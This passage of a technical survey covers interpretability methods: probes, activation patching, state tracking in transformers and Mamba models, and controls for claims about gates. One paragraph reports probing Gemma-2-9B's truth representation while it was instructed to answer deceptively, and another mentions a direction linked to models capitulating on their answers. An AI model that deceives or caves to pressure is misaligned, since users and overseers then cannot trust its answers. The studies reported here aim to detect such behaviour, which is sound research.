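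The algorithms differ in how many positions must be replaced. Suppose there are eight actions and the model uses the associative algorithm. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at position 1, so replacing that position is enough. After the first layer, the final answer depends on position 2, which now holds the combined effect of actions 1 and 2. After the second layer it depends on position 4, and after the third on position 8. The number of positions to replace therefore goes 1, 2, 4, 8, whereas under the sequential algorithm it would go 1, 2, 3, 4.

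| Algorithm | Probe for the order | Probe for parity | Positions to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Handles one more action per layer | Improves at the same rate, or stays flat | One more per layer |
| Parallel | Perfect after a fixed number of layers | Perfect after a fixed number of layers | One in early layers, then all |
| Associative | Handles twice as many actions per layer | Improves at the same rate, or stays flat | Twice as many per layer |
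| Parity-associative | Handles twice as many actions per layer | Perfect after a few layers | Twice as many per layer if the two final orders have the same parity; otherwise the answer moves only part of the way until all are replaced |

### Two algorithms from the same training

Most experiments used Pythia-160M, a small language model with 12 layers. Li and colleagues generated a million random sequences of 100 actions and trained models on 90% of them to give the order after every action. A 12-layer model that applied one action per layer could track only about 13 actions, so the sequential algorithm was not a plausible solution to the full task.

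The trained models fell into two groups, one that matched the predictions for the associative algorithm and one that matched the predictions for the parity-associative algorithm. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the parallel algorithm, even for three objects.

In both groups, the order probe improved roughly exponentially from layer to layer. The parity probe succeeded in early layers of parity-associative models, but only at the last layer or not at all in associative models. In parity-associative models trained on three objects, the order probe assigned the correct order a probability of about one third from around the second layer. Knowing only the parity would give the same probability, since three orders share each parity.

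The order probe can't separate the two groups of models because it improves in the same way in both. The parity probe does separate them, but it has the usual limits of probing. Some associative models don't encode parity linearly in any layer, even though the order they work out determines the parity. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe decodes.

Patching has the opposite weakness, because it shows what the answer depends on but not what the activations represent. When the two final orders have the same parity, both groups show the same doubling pattern. When the parities differ, the parity-associative models look roughly parallel. Averaging over all pairs gives a region where patching restores about half of the answer, which has many possible explanations. The researchers could interpret this result only after sorting the pairs by parity, which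 they could do because they already had a hypothesis about parity.

The two methods always agreed on which group a model belonged to. Even so, Li and colleagues describe the patterns as necessary but not sufficient evidence for either algorithm.

The least certain part is how a parity-associative model finds the rest of the order. Near the last layer of the three-object models, the activations for the six orders form a triangular prism. The even orders lie on one triangular face and the odd orders on the other, and each long edge joins an even order to an odd one. In one such pairing, both orders put the third object in the same place. Parity and the place of one object together identify the order.

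But a network can't combine the effects of two groups of actions using places alone. Suppose the first four actions put C in first place, and the network has recorded only where the next four would send an object from third place. That doesn't determine where C ends up, so the network would also need the parity of those four actions to work out their full effect. Li and colleagues leave this step vague in their written procedure, and they found that the models' way of carrying it out is brittle.

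### Parity heads and attention trees

Some early-layer attention heads in the parity-associative models attend almost exclusively to odd actions. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd actions than to even ones. With three objects, the top two heads in a parity-associative model scored 90.1% and 86.4%, while the top head in an associative model scored 3.3%. With five objects, the top head scored 83.6% in a parity-associative model and 5.9% in an associative model.

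Such a head can collect the odd actions, but a later component has to determine whether their count is odd. Li and colleagues don't identify that component or report ablating the heads. A good test would be to stop these heads from attending to one odd action, which should flip the parity of the answer and leave the rest of it unchanged.

In the associative models, the strongest attention links form a tree, with each layer reaching further back. The tree is untidy, and the researchers suspect it is several overlaid trees.

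### What pushes a model towards one algorithm

Two copies of the same model can learn different algorithms when they differ only in the order of their training data. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had already trained on ordinary text and the parity-associative one if they hadn't. Model size had little effect on which algorithm a model learned.

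Li and colleagues could also steer which algorithm a model learned. If they first trained a model on parity, it then learned the parity-associative algorithm, even if it was a Pythia model that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Untrained models that they first trained to predict the next token in artificial documents with recurring topics always learned the associative algorithm. Training on documents of random tokens first had no effect.

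Associative models generally coped with longer sequences than parity-associative models. In associative models, accuracy on the order and on parity fell below 98% at the same length. In parity-associative models, accuracy on the order dropped at shorter lengths than accuracy on parity. When the researchers lengthened the training sequences in stages, associative models trained on 25 actions could already handle 50, but parity-associative models could not.

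### Tracking part of the state

*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) found that many small transformers never learn to track more than parity or something like it. Four-layer models were trained from scratch on sequences of 100 actions. They gave the right order for the first few actions, and then their accuracy settled at a predictable level. Four objects have 12 orders of each parity, so a model that tracks only parity should get the order right one time in 12, or 8.3%. When these models got the parity right, they got the order right between 8.30% and 8.36% of the time.

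Other tasks have different classes instead of parity. If four objects can undergo only even rearrangements, their 12 possible orders fall into three classes of four. One model identified the class 99.96% of the time but the exact order only 24.98%. As with parity, the class depends on which actions occurred but not on their sequence.

LSTMs and GRUs also went through stages of partial tracking, but of a kind never seen in the standard transformers. Zhang and Li gave them five objects and only even rearrangements. This task has no shortcut like parity, and the transformers stayed at chance on it. All six recurrent networks that learned the task first tracked the places of two objects. Knowing those two places leaves three possible orders, and accuracy at this stage was near one third. The networks then reached nearly perfect accuracy, although one LSTM later lost it.

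This stage suits a network that reads one action at a time, because such a network can update the places of the two objects from each new action. It doesn't suit a network that combines stretches of actions, for the reason given above. But recurrence alone isn't enough. Small Mamba-2 models mostly got no further than classes like parity in similar tasks.

Zhang and Li then looked for a representation of the two places in the recurrent state. The 20 possible placements differed mainly along three directions in four of the networks and seven in the other two. When they copied the state along those directions from another sequence, the network continued from that sequence's placement for 90.0% to 99.9% of predictions over the next 50 positions. When they copied all the other directions instead, the network kept using its original placement for 89.1% to 99.9% of predictions. These results link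 the placement to a small subspace of the state but don't show which gates update it.

### Boxes and objects in plain English

A model can often look up the answer in ordinary text, but not in permutation tasks, where the answer depends on every action. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested CodeLlama-13B on passages that list the contents of seven boxes, describe changes such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and end with "Box 1 contains the".

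Tang and colleagues trained probes on the activations at the final word. Probes that predicted which box each object was in scored below 30% on the objects mentioned, where chance is about 12%. Probes that predicted whether an object was in the box being asked about scored nearly 90%, where chance is 50%. If the model applied the changes one layer at a time, the box's earlier contents would be easier to decode in earlier layers, but they were not. They conclude that the model keeps no running record of all the boxes and gathers what it needs once it reaches the question. They suspect their results differ from Li and colleagues' because the text names the objects, so the model can look back at them.

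Adding an object works through four groups of attention heads. The first group links the object to its box, the next two pass on the object's position in the text, and the last uses that position to find the object and raise its probability.

Removing an object works differently. A probe could read "removed" from both the object's name and the box number, and was more accurate at the box number. But erasing this information at the box number had no effect on the removed object, while erasing it at the object's name in early layers made the model treat the object as present again. The model therefore seems to mark the object as removed from everywhere rather than from a particular box.

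This mechanism predicts that if the hat is in Box 3 and the text says "Remove the hat from Box 0", the model will wrongly treat the hat as gone from Box 3. This happened in 84% of tests on CodeLlama-13B and 49% on Llama-3.1-70B. Erasing the mark at the best single layer fixed 66% and 59% of those errors, respectively. The mechanism also predicts errors when the text removes an object and then puts it back. CodeLlama-13B made that error 62% of the time, but Llama-3.1-70B did so only 1% of the time, so it must have some way to override the mark.

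### Line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues provide the most complete link between a probed algorithm and the parts of a large language model. They found the curved code for the number of characters in a line and worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku builds and uses this count.

In the main example, the lines are at most 50 characters wide, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". Adding a space and the word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new line. To predict this, the model has to count the characters in the current line, work out the line width from earlier lines, find the remaining room, and compare that with the length of the next word.

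Five attention heads in the first layer do most of the counting. Their combined output predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, compared with 0.97 for 11 heads across the first two layers. The model records the line width separately, at the tokens that end each line.

Other heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare the count with the line width. An attention head attends to an earlier token when its weights align that token's vector with the current token's. In the residual stream, the vectors for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. A boundary head's weights rotate them so that each count aligns almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. As a result, the head attends strongly to the end of the previous line when the current line is nearly full. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

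One boundary head produces similar output with 5 characters left and with 17, so it isn't enough on its own. The model has several, each tuned to a different distance from the edge, and their summed output separates all the distances. The number of characters left and the length of the next word then lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an area under the curve of 0.91.

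The interventions support this account. Erasing the directions that hold the count substantially hurt the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the value for the space left on the line, which occupies two dimensions, also changed whether the model broke the line. Interventions based on probes don't always work this well. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, pushing activations along the probes' directions failed to change the carries in column addition correctly.

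### Reading and changing Mamba's recurrent state

In Mamba models, each layer carries a recurrent state from token to token, and a residual stream connects the layers, so researchers can look for a variable in either place. In Mamba-2, the same gate controls both how much of the state a layer erases and how much it writes, which makes exact counting hard.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, compared the two places. They used a Jacobian lens, which estimates how small changes in the activations affect the model's final layer and uses this to translate activations into words. Unlike a probe, it needs no training on labelled examples. They tested whether it could recover concepts that a model needs on the way to an answer but that are neither in the prompt nor in the answer. A score of 1 means that the concept always ranks first in at least one layer.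 These are the results for Mamba-2:

| Task | Residual stream | Recurrent state | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with two steps | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Several languages | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Correcting typos | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |

Scrambling the state's coordinates lowered the combined scores on every task, though the poetry score fell only to 0.092. In the other Mamba models, the state also did better than the residual stream on most tasks.

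The recurrent state can hold a concept while the residual stream doesn't show it. One prompt asks what lies across the northern border of the US state that contains the Space Needle. In one layer's recurrent state, "Seattle" ranks first from the word "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it drops out of the top 100 in every layer while the model reads "its northern border", and then returns. The answer depends on Washington state rather than Seattle, so "Seattle" may be only an association. On another prompt, the concept was readable in the residual stream but never in the recurrent state.

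Being easier to read didn't make the state easier to change. Wang and Reid inserted a concept into either the state or the residual stream and asked the model to name it. Mamba-3 succeeded in 49 of 101 trials with the state and 6 of 101 with the residual stream. Despite the scores above, Mamba-2 succeeded in only 4 of 99 trials with the state and none with the residual stream.

Changing a step in the model's reasoning was even harder. If a question requires the model to identify Brazil and then its language, Portuguese, replacing Brazil with Mexico should produce Spanish, but edited models often answered "Mexico". With Wang and Reid's own steering method, editing Mamba-3's state alone produced the right new answer in 16 of 90 trials, while editing both the state and the residual stream never did. The 16 successes are a better result than they seem because the unedited model answered only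 27 of the 90 original questions correctly.

### From a probe to Mamba's gates

*Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) traced a failure in two large Mamba-2 models to their gates. The prompt gives a person's name and then a phone book, and the model has to give that person's number. Since the name comes first, the model needs to store only one entry. Its gates should open for that entry and stay nearly shut for the rest, much as the number unit in the agreement LSTM stored the subject and ignored later nouns.

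The models did poorly on long phone books. Putting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the accuracy of one of them, an 8-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. Yarden and colleagues then ran the model on the unmarked list but replaced the gate values at the ten digits of the right number with those from the marked list. Accuracy rose nearly to the marked list's level. The reverse swap lowered accuracy to the unmarked list's level. Just scaling up the gates at those ten digits made the model almost perfect.

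Probes showed why the gates don't open without the marker. With the marker, a linear probe on the residual stream could distinguish the right entry from the others within one or two layers. Without it, the probe took nearly ten layers to reach its best score. Probes on the gates lagged by several more layers, and by then the model had passed some of the layers where storing the number matters most. In an LSTM, the gates also receive the previous hidden state, so a unit like the "remember flag" can control them directly. A Mamba gate depends on the current token's activations, so information from earlier in the text has to reach those activations through the layers below.

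Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, had less success linking gates to a function. They selected the Mamba-2 heads (groups of channels that share a gate) whose gates respond most specifically to the token that starts a text. Suppressing the output of these heads raised the model's prediction loss by 1.5 to 7.3 nats, but altering the gate values used to select them changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats. Suppressing a second set of heads, which had only 13 of 254 in common with the first, had at least as large an effect as suppressing the first set.

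These results don't contradict those of Yarden and colleagues, who changed the gates at the ten tokens that held the answer and measured whether the model could retrieve it. Jiang and Zhang measured the loss on ordinary text, at the start of a document and at line breaks. But their heads clearly do something that the heads' response to the starting token doesn't explain.

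## When a variable can be decoded but is not used

A signal that a probe can decode may play little or no part in what a network does, as with the gates that Jiang and Zhang altered in Mamba-2. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups working mostly on language models explained how this can happen and proposed checks for it. Their arguments also apply to gates and memory cells, with some complications because gates multiply other values.

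### Probes that learn the task themselves

A word's activations nearly always reveal which word it is. A flexible probe can therefore memorise from its training data that "cat" is a noun and "eat" is a verb. It will then predict parts of speech well even if the network doesn't distinguish nouns from verbs.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring a probe's selectivity, which is its accuracy on real part-of-speech labels minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. A probe can only learn these arbitrary labels by memorising one for each word.

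They tried this on ELMo, a language model built from LSTM layers:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe is 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real task and 21.6 points better on the random one, so its extra capacity helps almost entirely with memorising. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead may arise because word identity is easier to decode there.

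Selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe, since a probe can only memorise labels for words it can tell apart. This problem affected *Probing via Prompting* (2022), where the prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on random labels. That score would make it the least selective method tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise.

Labelling by word also suits parts of speech better than it suits a running total or a mode. Those variables depend on everything the network has read, so their control labels should too. A similar issue arose in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), because its targets varied with a state's position in a chain of reasoning. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the paper's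 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

For the arithmetic GRU, a suitable control would be to shuffle the values of the 21 integers, so that 3 might count as −8, and compute the running total from the new values. Suppose the network just stored which words it had read, and the probe did the adding. The probe should then predict the shuffled total about as well as the real one. If it does much worse on the shuffled total, the network has at least encoded the numbers by size. (The shuffled values should have little correlation with the real ones.)

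### Whether a simpler probe is better

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing a representation $R$ reduces uncertainty about a property $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains once the representation is known. A probe's average prediction loss can't be lower than $H(T \mid R)$, so every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the best probe gives the tightest bound. On this view, if a probe can learn to predict the property from the representation, the information is there, so it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes the property or the probe learned the task.

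The second argument is more damaging to probing in general. A network computes its activations from the text, so the activations can't contain more information about the property than the text does. If no two texts produce the same activations, the activations contain just as much. A perfect probe would then measure how much information the text contains about the property, which is a fact about language and doesn't depend on the network.

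The difference between a variable being decodable and being used matters when choosing between algorithms. The expression read so far determines both the cumulative total and the recursive result, so if every expression leaves the arithmetic GRU in a slightly different state, a perfect probe could recover both, whichever strategy the network follows. An exact counter is an exception because different sequences with the same count leave it in the same state, so the order of the symbols is lost. But trained gates rarely open or close completely, so traces of earlier input usually survive.

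In practice, probes can miss information that is present. Pimentel and colleagues used large non-linear probes to compare BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In six of eleven languages, BERT appeared to contain less information about parts of speech than fastText. In theory, BERT must contain at least as much, since its activations also identify the word, but the probes had limited training data. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easy information is to extract, but they don't define ease of extraction.

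When the aim is to explain a mechanism, it is natural to call information easy to extract if the network's next component can extract it. By this definition, a linear probe suits activations that feed a linear component, such as the arithmetic GRU's output layer.

### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort directly. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a first batch without any help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on that batch, and she uses its predictions to compress the next batch, then they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. If there are $n$ labels in all, $m$ of them in the first batch, and each can take $K$ values, the number of bits is

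$$L = m\log_2 K + \sum_{j=m+1}^{n}\log_2\frac{1}{q_j}$$

where $q_j$ is the probability that the latest probe gives to the correct value of label $j$.

Without a probe, 1,000 yes-or-no labels take one bit each to encode. If a probe gives every correct label a probability of 0.9 after training on 100 examples, those first 100 labels still take one bit each, but the other 900 take about 0.15 bits each, for a total of about 237 bits. A probe that predicts at chance until it has trained on 800 examples, and then does equally well, needs about 830 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the pattern the first one found in the activations is much clearer.

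On ELMo, code length separated real labels from random ones even where accuracy ranked them the wrong way round:

| ELMo activations | Accuracy, parts of speech | Accuracy, random labels | Code length, parts of speech | Code length, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, before any LSTM layer | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
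| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on the word vectors. Eight were more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but all ten gave a shorter code length for the real labels.

They also compared ELMo with a version that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights in the layers above. Probes for parts of speech scored 97.8% on the first layer of the trained network and 95.7% on the first layer of the random one, but the code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. A probe can therefore be very accurate even on recurrent layers that have learned nothing. Even a short code shows only that information is easy to extract, and the network may still not use it.

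### Information that the task doesn't require

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on tasks for which a chosen property was useless, then probed for that property. The main task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. To make tense useless, they kept only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. They then froze the network and trained a probe on other sentences to tell past from present tense. They did the same for the grammatical number of the subject and the object. For comparison, they trained the same network on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs.

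These are the probe accuracies for an LSTM that reads the sentence in both directions, where guessing would score 50%:

| Property | Ready-made word vectors, property varies in training | Ready-made word vectors, property never varies | Word vectors learned from scratch, property varies | Word vectors learned from scratch, property never varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 80.4% | 78.4% | 63.9% | 62.9% |
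| Subject number | 81.5% | 78.9% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Object number | 72.7% | 72.8% | 63.9% | 62.0% |

Whether the property varied in training made little difference to how well a probe could decode it. The pretrained word vectors, which already contained grammatical information, mattered much more. But probes could still decode the properties to some extent without those vectors. Different words put the network in different states, and some of that difference remains at the end of the sentence.

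In a second experiment, the task was to judge whether two strings of a's and b's start with the same letter. Half the strings had a "c" inserted at a random place. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. The probe did worse on smaller networks, which have less room for irrelevant information. A successful probe on the 15-unit arithmetic GRU is therefore somewhat better evidence that the network uses the variable than it would be on a network with hundreds of units.

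The gates of the arithmetic GRU and the agreement LSTM may likewise carry traces of a variable only because it is in the hidden state. Pimentel and colleagues' argument makes the dependence exact:

$$I(v; \mathbf{g}_t) \le I(v; \mathbf{h}_{t-1}, \mathbf{x}_t)$$

for any variable $v$ and gates $\mathbf{g}_t$. The gates can't contain more information about the variable than their inputs do.

### Removing the variable

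If a network uses a variable, removing that variable should make the network perform worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this idea to test BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe on BERT's final layer, removed the directions the probe relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process until probes did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict each word from the edited activations.

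Any edit this large might do damage, so as a control they also removed the same number of random directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, later repeated three of the tests with gentler ways of removing a property. One of them, mean projection, removes a single direction per label, the one that runs from the average activation for all the other labels to the average for that label. In the version of the task shown here, BERT can see the word it has to predict, and the unedited model scores 94%:

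| Property | Probe accuracy | Elazar: property removed | Elazar: random directions removed | Mean projection: property removed | Mean projection: random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Fine-grained parts of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% | 94.1% |
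| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | – | – |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | – | – |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% | – | – |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a variable that BERT encodes but doesn't use in its final layer. A probe identifies them with about 84% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing "no boundary", yet BERT predicts words slightly better when they are removed from that layer. When Elazar and colleagues instead removed them from the middle layers and hid the word BERT had to predict, its predictions became slightly less accurate. BERT may use the boundaries in earlier layers and carry them to the final layer without using them again.

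The results for grammatical relations are much less clear. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of the activations' 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties. Mean projection removes only 41 directions, which still lowers accuracy, but by 15 points instead of 87.

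The comparison with random directions may make mean projection look better than it is. Activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along most others, so removing 41 random directions removes very little of the activity. A fairer control would remove directions that carry as much of the activity as the targeted ones. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a control of this kind on Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images. Removing a direction that separates text from images hurt a spatial task 15.2 points more than a logic task. Removing other directions with the same amount of activity produced no such difference (−1.9 ± 3.6 points).

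Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the edited network the correct labels as an extra input. Its accuracy returned to about 97%, so the missing labels could account for the earlier drop.

### Interventions that change too little or too much

These removal methods remove only what a linear probe can read. After Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, later layers restored most of the information, and probes there scored only 6 to 13 points lower than before. If an edited network behaves normally, it may have rebuilt the variable from a form that the edit missed.

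In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) tried to measure both kinds of failure in BERT, using subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "The boy with the keys [opens] the door". An intervention on the subject's grammatical number should change it completely and leave the grammatical number of "keys" unchanged. They checked this with separate validation probes, trained on sentences that were not used to design the intervention.

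Suppose the intervention is meant to turn a singular subject into a plural one. If the validation probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If the probability of "plural" for "keys" also drops from 0.8 to 0.6, where the largest possible change was 0.8, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. (Hewitt and Liang use the same name for a different measure.) Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, here 0.82.

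No method was reliable in every layer. Linear methods did better in late layers, and non-linear ones in early and middle layers. Methods that switched the variable to its other value were more reliable in every layer than methods that tried to erase it. The more reliable methods also changed BERT's answers more. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, and its own method was usually more reliable than three older ones. All these scores rely on validation probes, so they can miss any copy of the variable that those probes can't decode.

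An intervention can also fail because it acts on too few directions. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tried to change how errors in a model's written reasoning spread. Pushing along a single probe direction had almost no effect and did no better than pushing along random directions. Pushing along eight probe directions at once changed 14 of 57 cases in one category. But the push had to be very strong, and strong pushes can put a network into states it would never reach by itself. For this reason, *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) checks how much the model's text changes overall. If the text is nearly identical, a null result is weak evidence that the variable doesn't matter.

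Interventions can easily push gates outside their normal range. A forget gate can't exceed 1, but adding a probe's weight vector to the gates could push one to 1.3. The cell would then multiply its contents by 1.3 at every step, and after ten steps they would be almost 14 times too large. Replacing a gate with its average can also give it a value it never normally takes. An input gate that is 1 for one word in six and 0 otherwise averages about 0.17, and fixing it there would let a little of every word into the cell.

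The remaining problem is redundant copies, like the ten short-range units in the agreement LSTM. Zhang and colleagues suspect similar redundancy in the model Emu3. Removing the direction from early layers or from late layers harmed the same tasks to almost the same degree, which suggests two copies. In a recurrent network, a copy elsewhere in the hidden state can also restore the value of an edited cell at the next step.

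### Readable directions that don't drive behaviour

The direction a probe reads sometimes affects behaviour. In the agreement LSTM, correcting the activations along the probes' weights improved the network's choice of verb. Several experiments from 2026 had less success. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict what kind of event would come next while a model wrote a story. The probes did best on Gemma, with an average precision of 0.754 compared with 0.701 for OLMo. But pushing activations along the probe's direction for social events changed how many social events OLMo wrote and had no comparable effect on Gemma. The comparison used only 30 stories per condition, and other settings might have worked on Gemma.

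*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) suggests that weak probes are part of the problem. It tested the effect of removing a direction linked to models flipping their answers. The probes scored 0.632, 0.710 and 0.778 in three models, and removing the direction had an effect only in the model with the highest score, where flips fell by 4.8 percentage points. Even the weakest probe was significantly better than chance, so statistical significance is a poor guide to whether removing a direction will have an effect.

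Zhang and colleagues studied BAGEL and Janus-Pro, models that both interpret and generate images. They could decode spatial information from the pathway for interpreting images, but removing a direction specifically harmed spatial reasoning only in the generating pathway. The lack of a specific effect in the interpreting pathway is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing the direction there harmed all kinds of tasks, which would have made any spatial effect hard to see.

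In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied the truth probe of Bürger and colleagues to Gemma-2-9B while the model was under instructions to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features of which few are active at once, to obtain 16,384 features. They ranked these features once by how closely each lined up with the probe's weights, and once by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to a small change in the feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

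Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the model's answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%. On statements not used for the rankings, the first two figures were closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%. Tiwari and colleagues changed 17.6% of answers when they chose features by both the probe's weights and the features' activity. A feature can line up well with the probe and still contribute little because it is rarely active.

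### Why large weights can point to the wrong gate

Likewise, a gate that stays near 1 adds only a constant to the probe's sum, however large its weight. Even so, *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how Dalvi and colleagues (2019) used weights to pick out individual units automatically.

Correlated units cause more trouble. In the arithmetic GRU, masking a probe's weights showed that one unit predicted minus scope almost perfectly even though several had large weights. A unit can even get a large weight when it contains nothing about the variable. Suppose gate A responds to minus scope and to whether the current word is a number, while gate B responds only to the current word:

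| Under a minus? | Current word | Gate A | Gate B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Number | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Yes | Other | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| No | Number | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| No | Other | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

The best linear probe subtracts B from A, which gives both gates equally large weights and predicts perfectly. If the four cases are equally common, gate A alone gets three out of four right, and gate B alone does no better than guessing. The probe uses B to cancel the effect of the current word. Anyone who went by the weights would conclude that both gates carry minus scope.

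### What a gate multiplies

A gate has no effect of its own. If an experimenter changes an LSTM's forget gate by $\Delta f_t$ and its input gate by $\Delta i_t$, the memory cell changes by

$$\Delta c_t = \Delta f_t\, c_{t-1} + \Delta i_t\, \tilde{c}_t$$

When an LSTM cell is empty, its forget gate has no effect. For instance, shutting the forget gate of unit 988 in the agreement LSTM would change almost nothing after a plural subject, but it would erase the stored grammatical number after a singular one. For a GRU in the notation of Hupkes and colleagues, changing the update gate by $\Delta z_t$ changes the unit by $\Delta z_t(h_{t-1} - \tilde{h}_t)$, so the gate has no effect when the old and proposed values are equal.

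The same gate value can also serve opposite purposes. A network that follows the cumulative strategy could open the same input gates by the same amount in add mode and subtract mode, and use the proposed value to set the sign. The cells would receive the correct signed number, but a probe on those gates would not detect the mode. The mode would be detectable from the amount written, $i_t\tilde{c}_t$.

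### Controls for a claim about a gate

Suppose the claim is that a particular gate carries out a step of an algorithm, such as keeping later nouns out of a cell that holds the subject's number. The following checks deal with the problems above:

- Feed the recorded hidden states and words into gates with random weights of the same size, and train the same probe on them. The score on the real gates counts as evidence only if it is clearly higher.
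- Train a separate probe on each gate, with its own offset, instead of comparing weights within one large probe.
- Compare the gate's value on the same word in contexts that differ in the variable and as little else as possible. "Cars" as the subject and "cars" after "The boy near the" would be one such pair. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, shows why the rest has to match. In one of Sion's experiments on choices between routes, a probe could work out the route a model hadn't taken by identifying the one it had.
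- Record the value the gate multiplies, and check that the product changes the cell as the algorithm requires.
- Copy the gate's value from one run into another at a single step, and leave the stored and proposed values alone. This keeps the gate within its normal range. Do it in both directions, as Yarden and colleagues did with Mamba-2, and compare the effect with that of copying other gates or copying at other steps.
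- If nothing happens, check that the cell itself changed, then repeat the test with any other units that carry the same variable edited too.

Canby and colleagues needed further probes to estimate whether their interventions on BERT had worked. A gate experiment has the advantage that the equation for $\Delta c_t$ gives the immediate change in the cell exactly.

A failed test of a gate can be uninformative. Suppose an experimenter forces open the input gate of unit 988 at "cars" in "The boy near the cars", expecting the network to choose a plural verb. The open gate lets in the unit's proposed value at that word. If much of that value comes from a fixed offset, it could be the value for "singular" even at "cars", and the network would still choose "greets". The experimenter therefore has to record the proposed value before predicting what opening the gate will do.

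## Whether the evidence picks out one algorithm

Even if the checks in the last section show that a variable is both decodable and used, the network might not run the algorithm that suggested the variable, because several algorithms can share it. Researchers use a formal standard called causal abstraction to decide whether a network runs an algorithm, but two papers from 2025 show that many algorithms can meet this standard for the same network.

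### Swapping a value in a three-number sum

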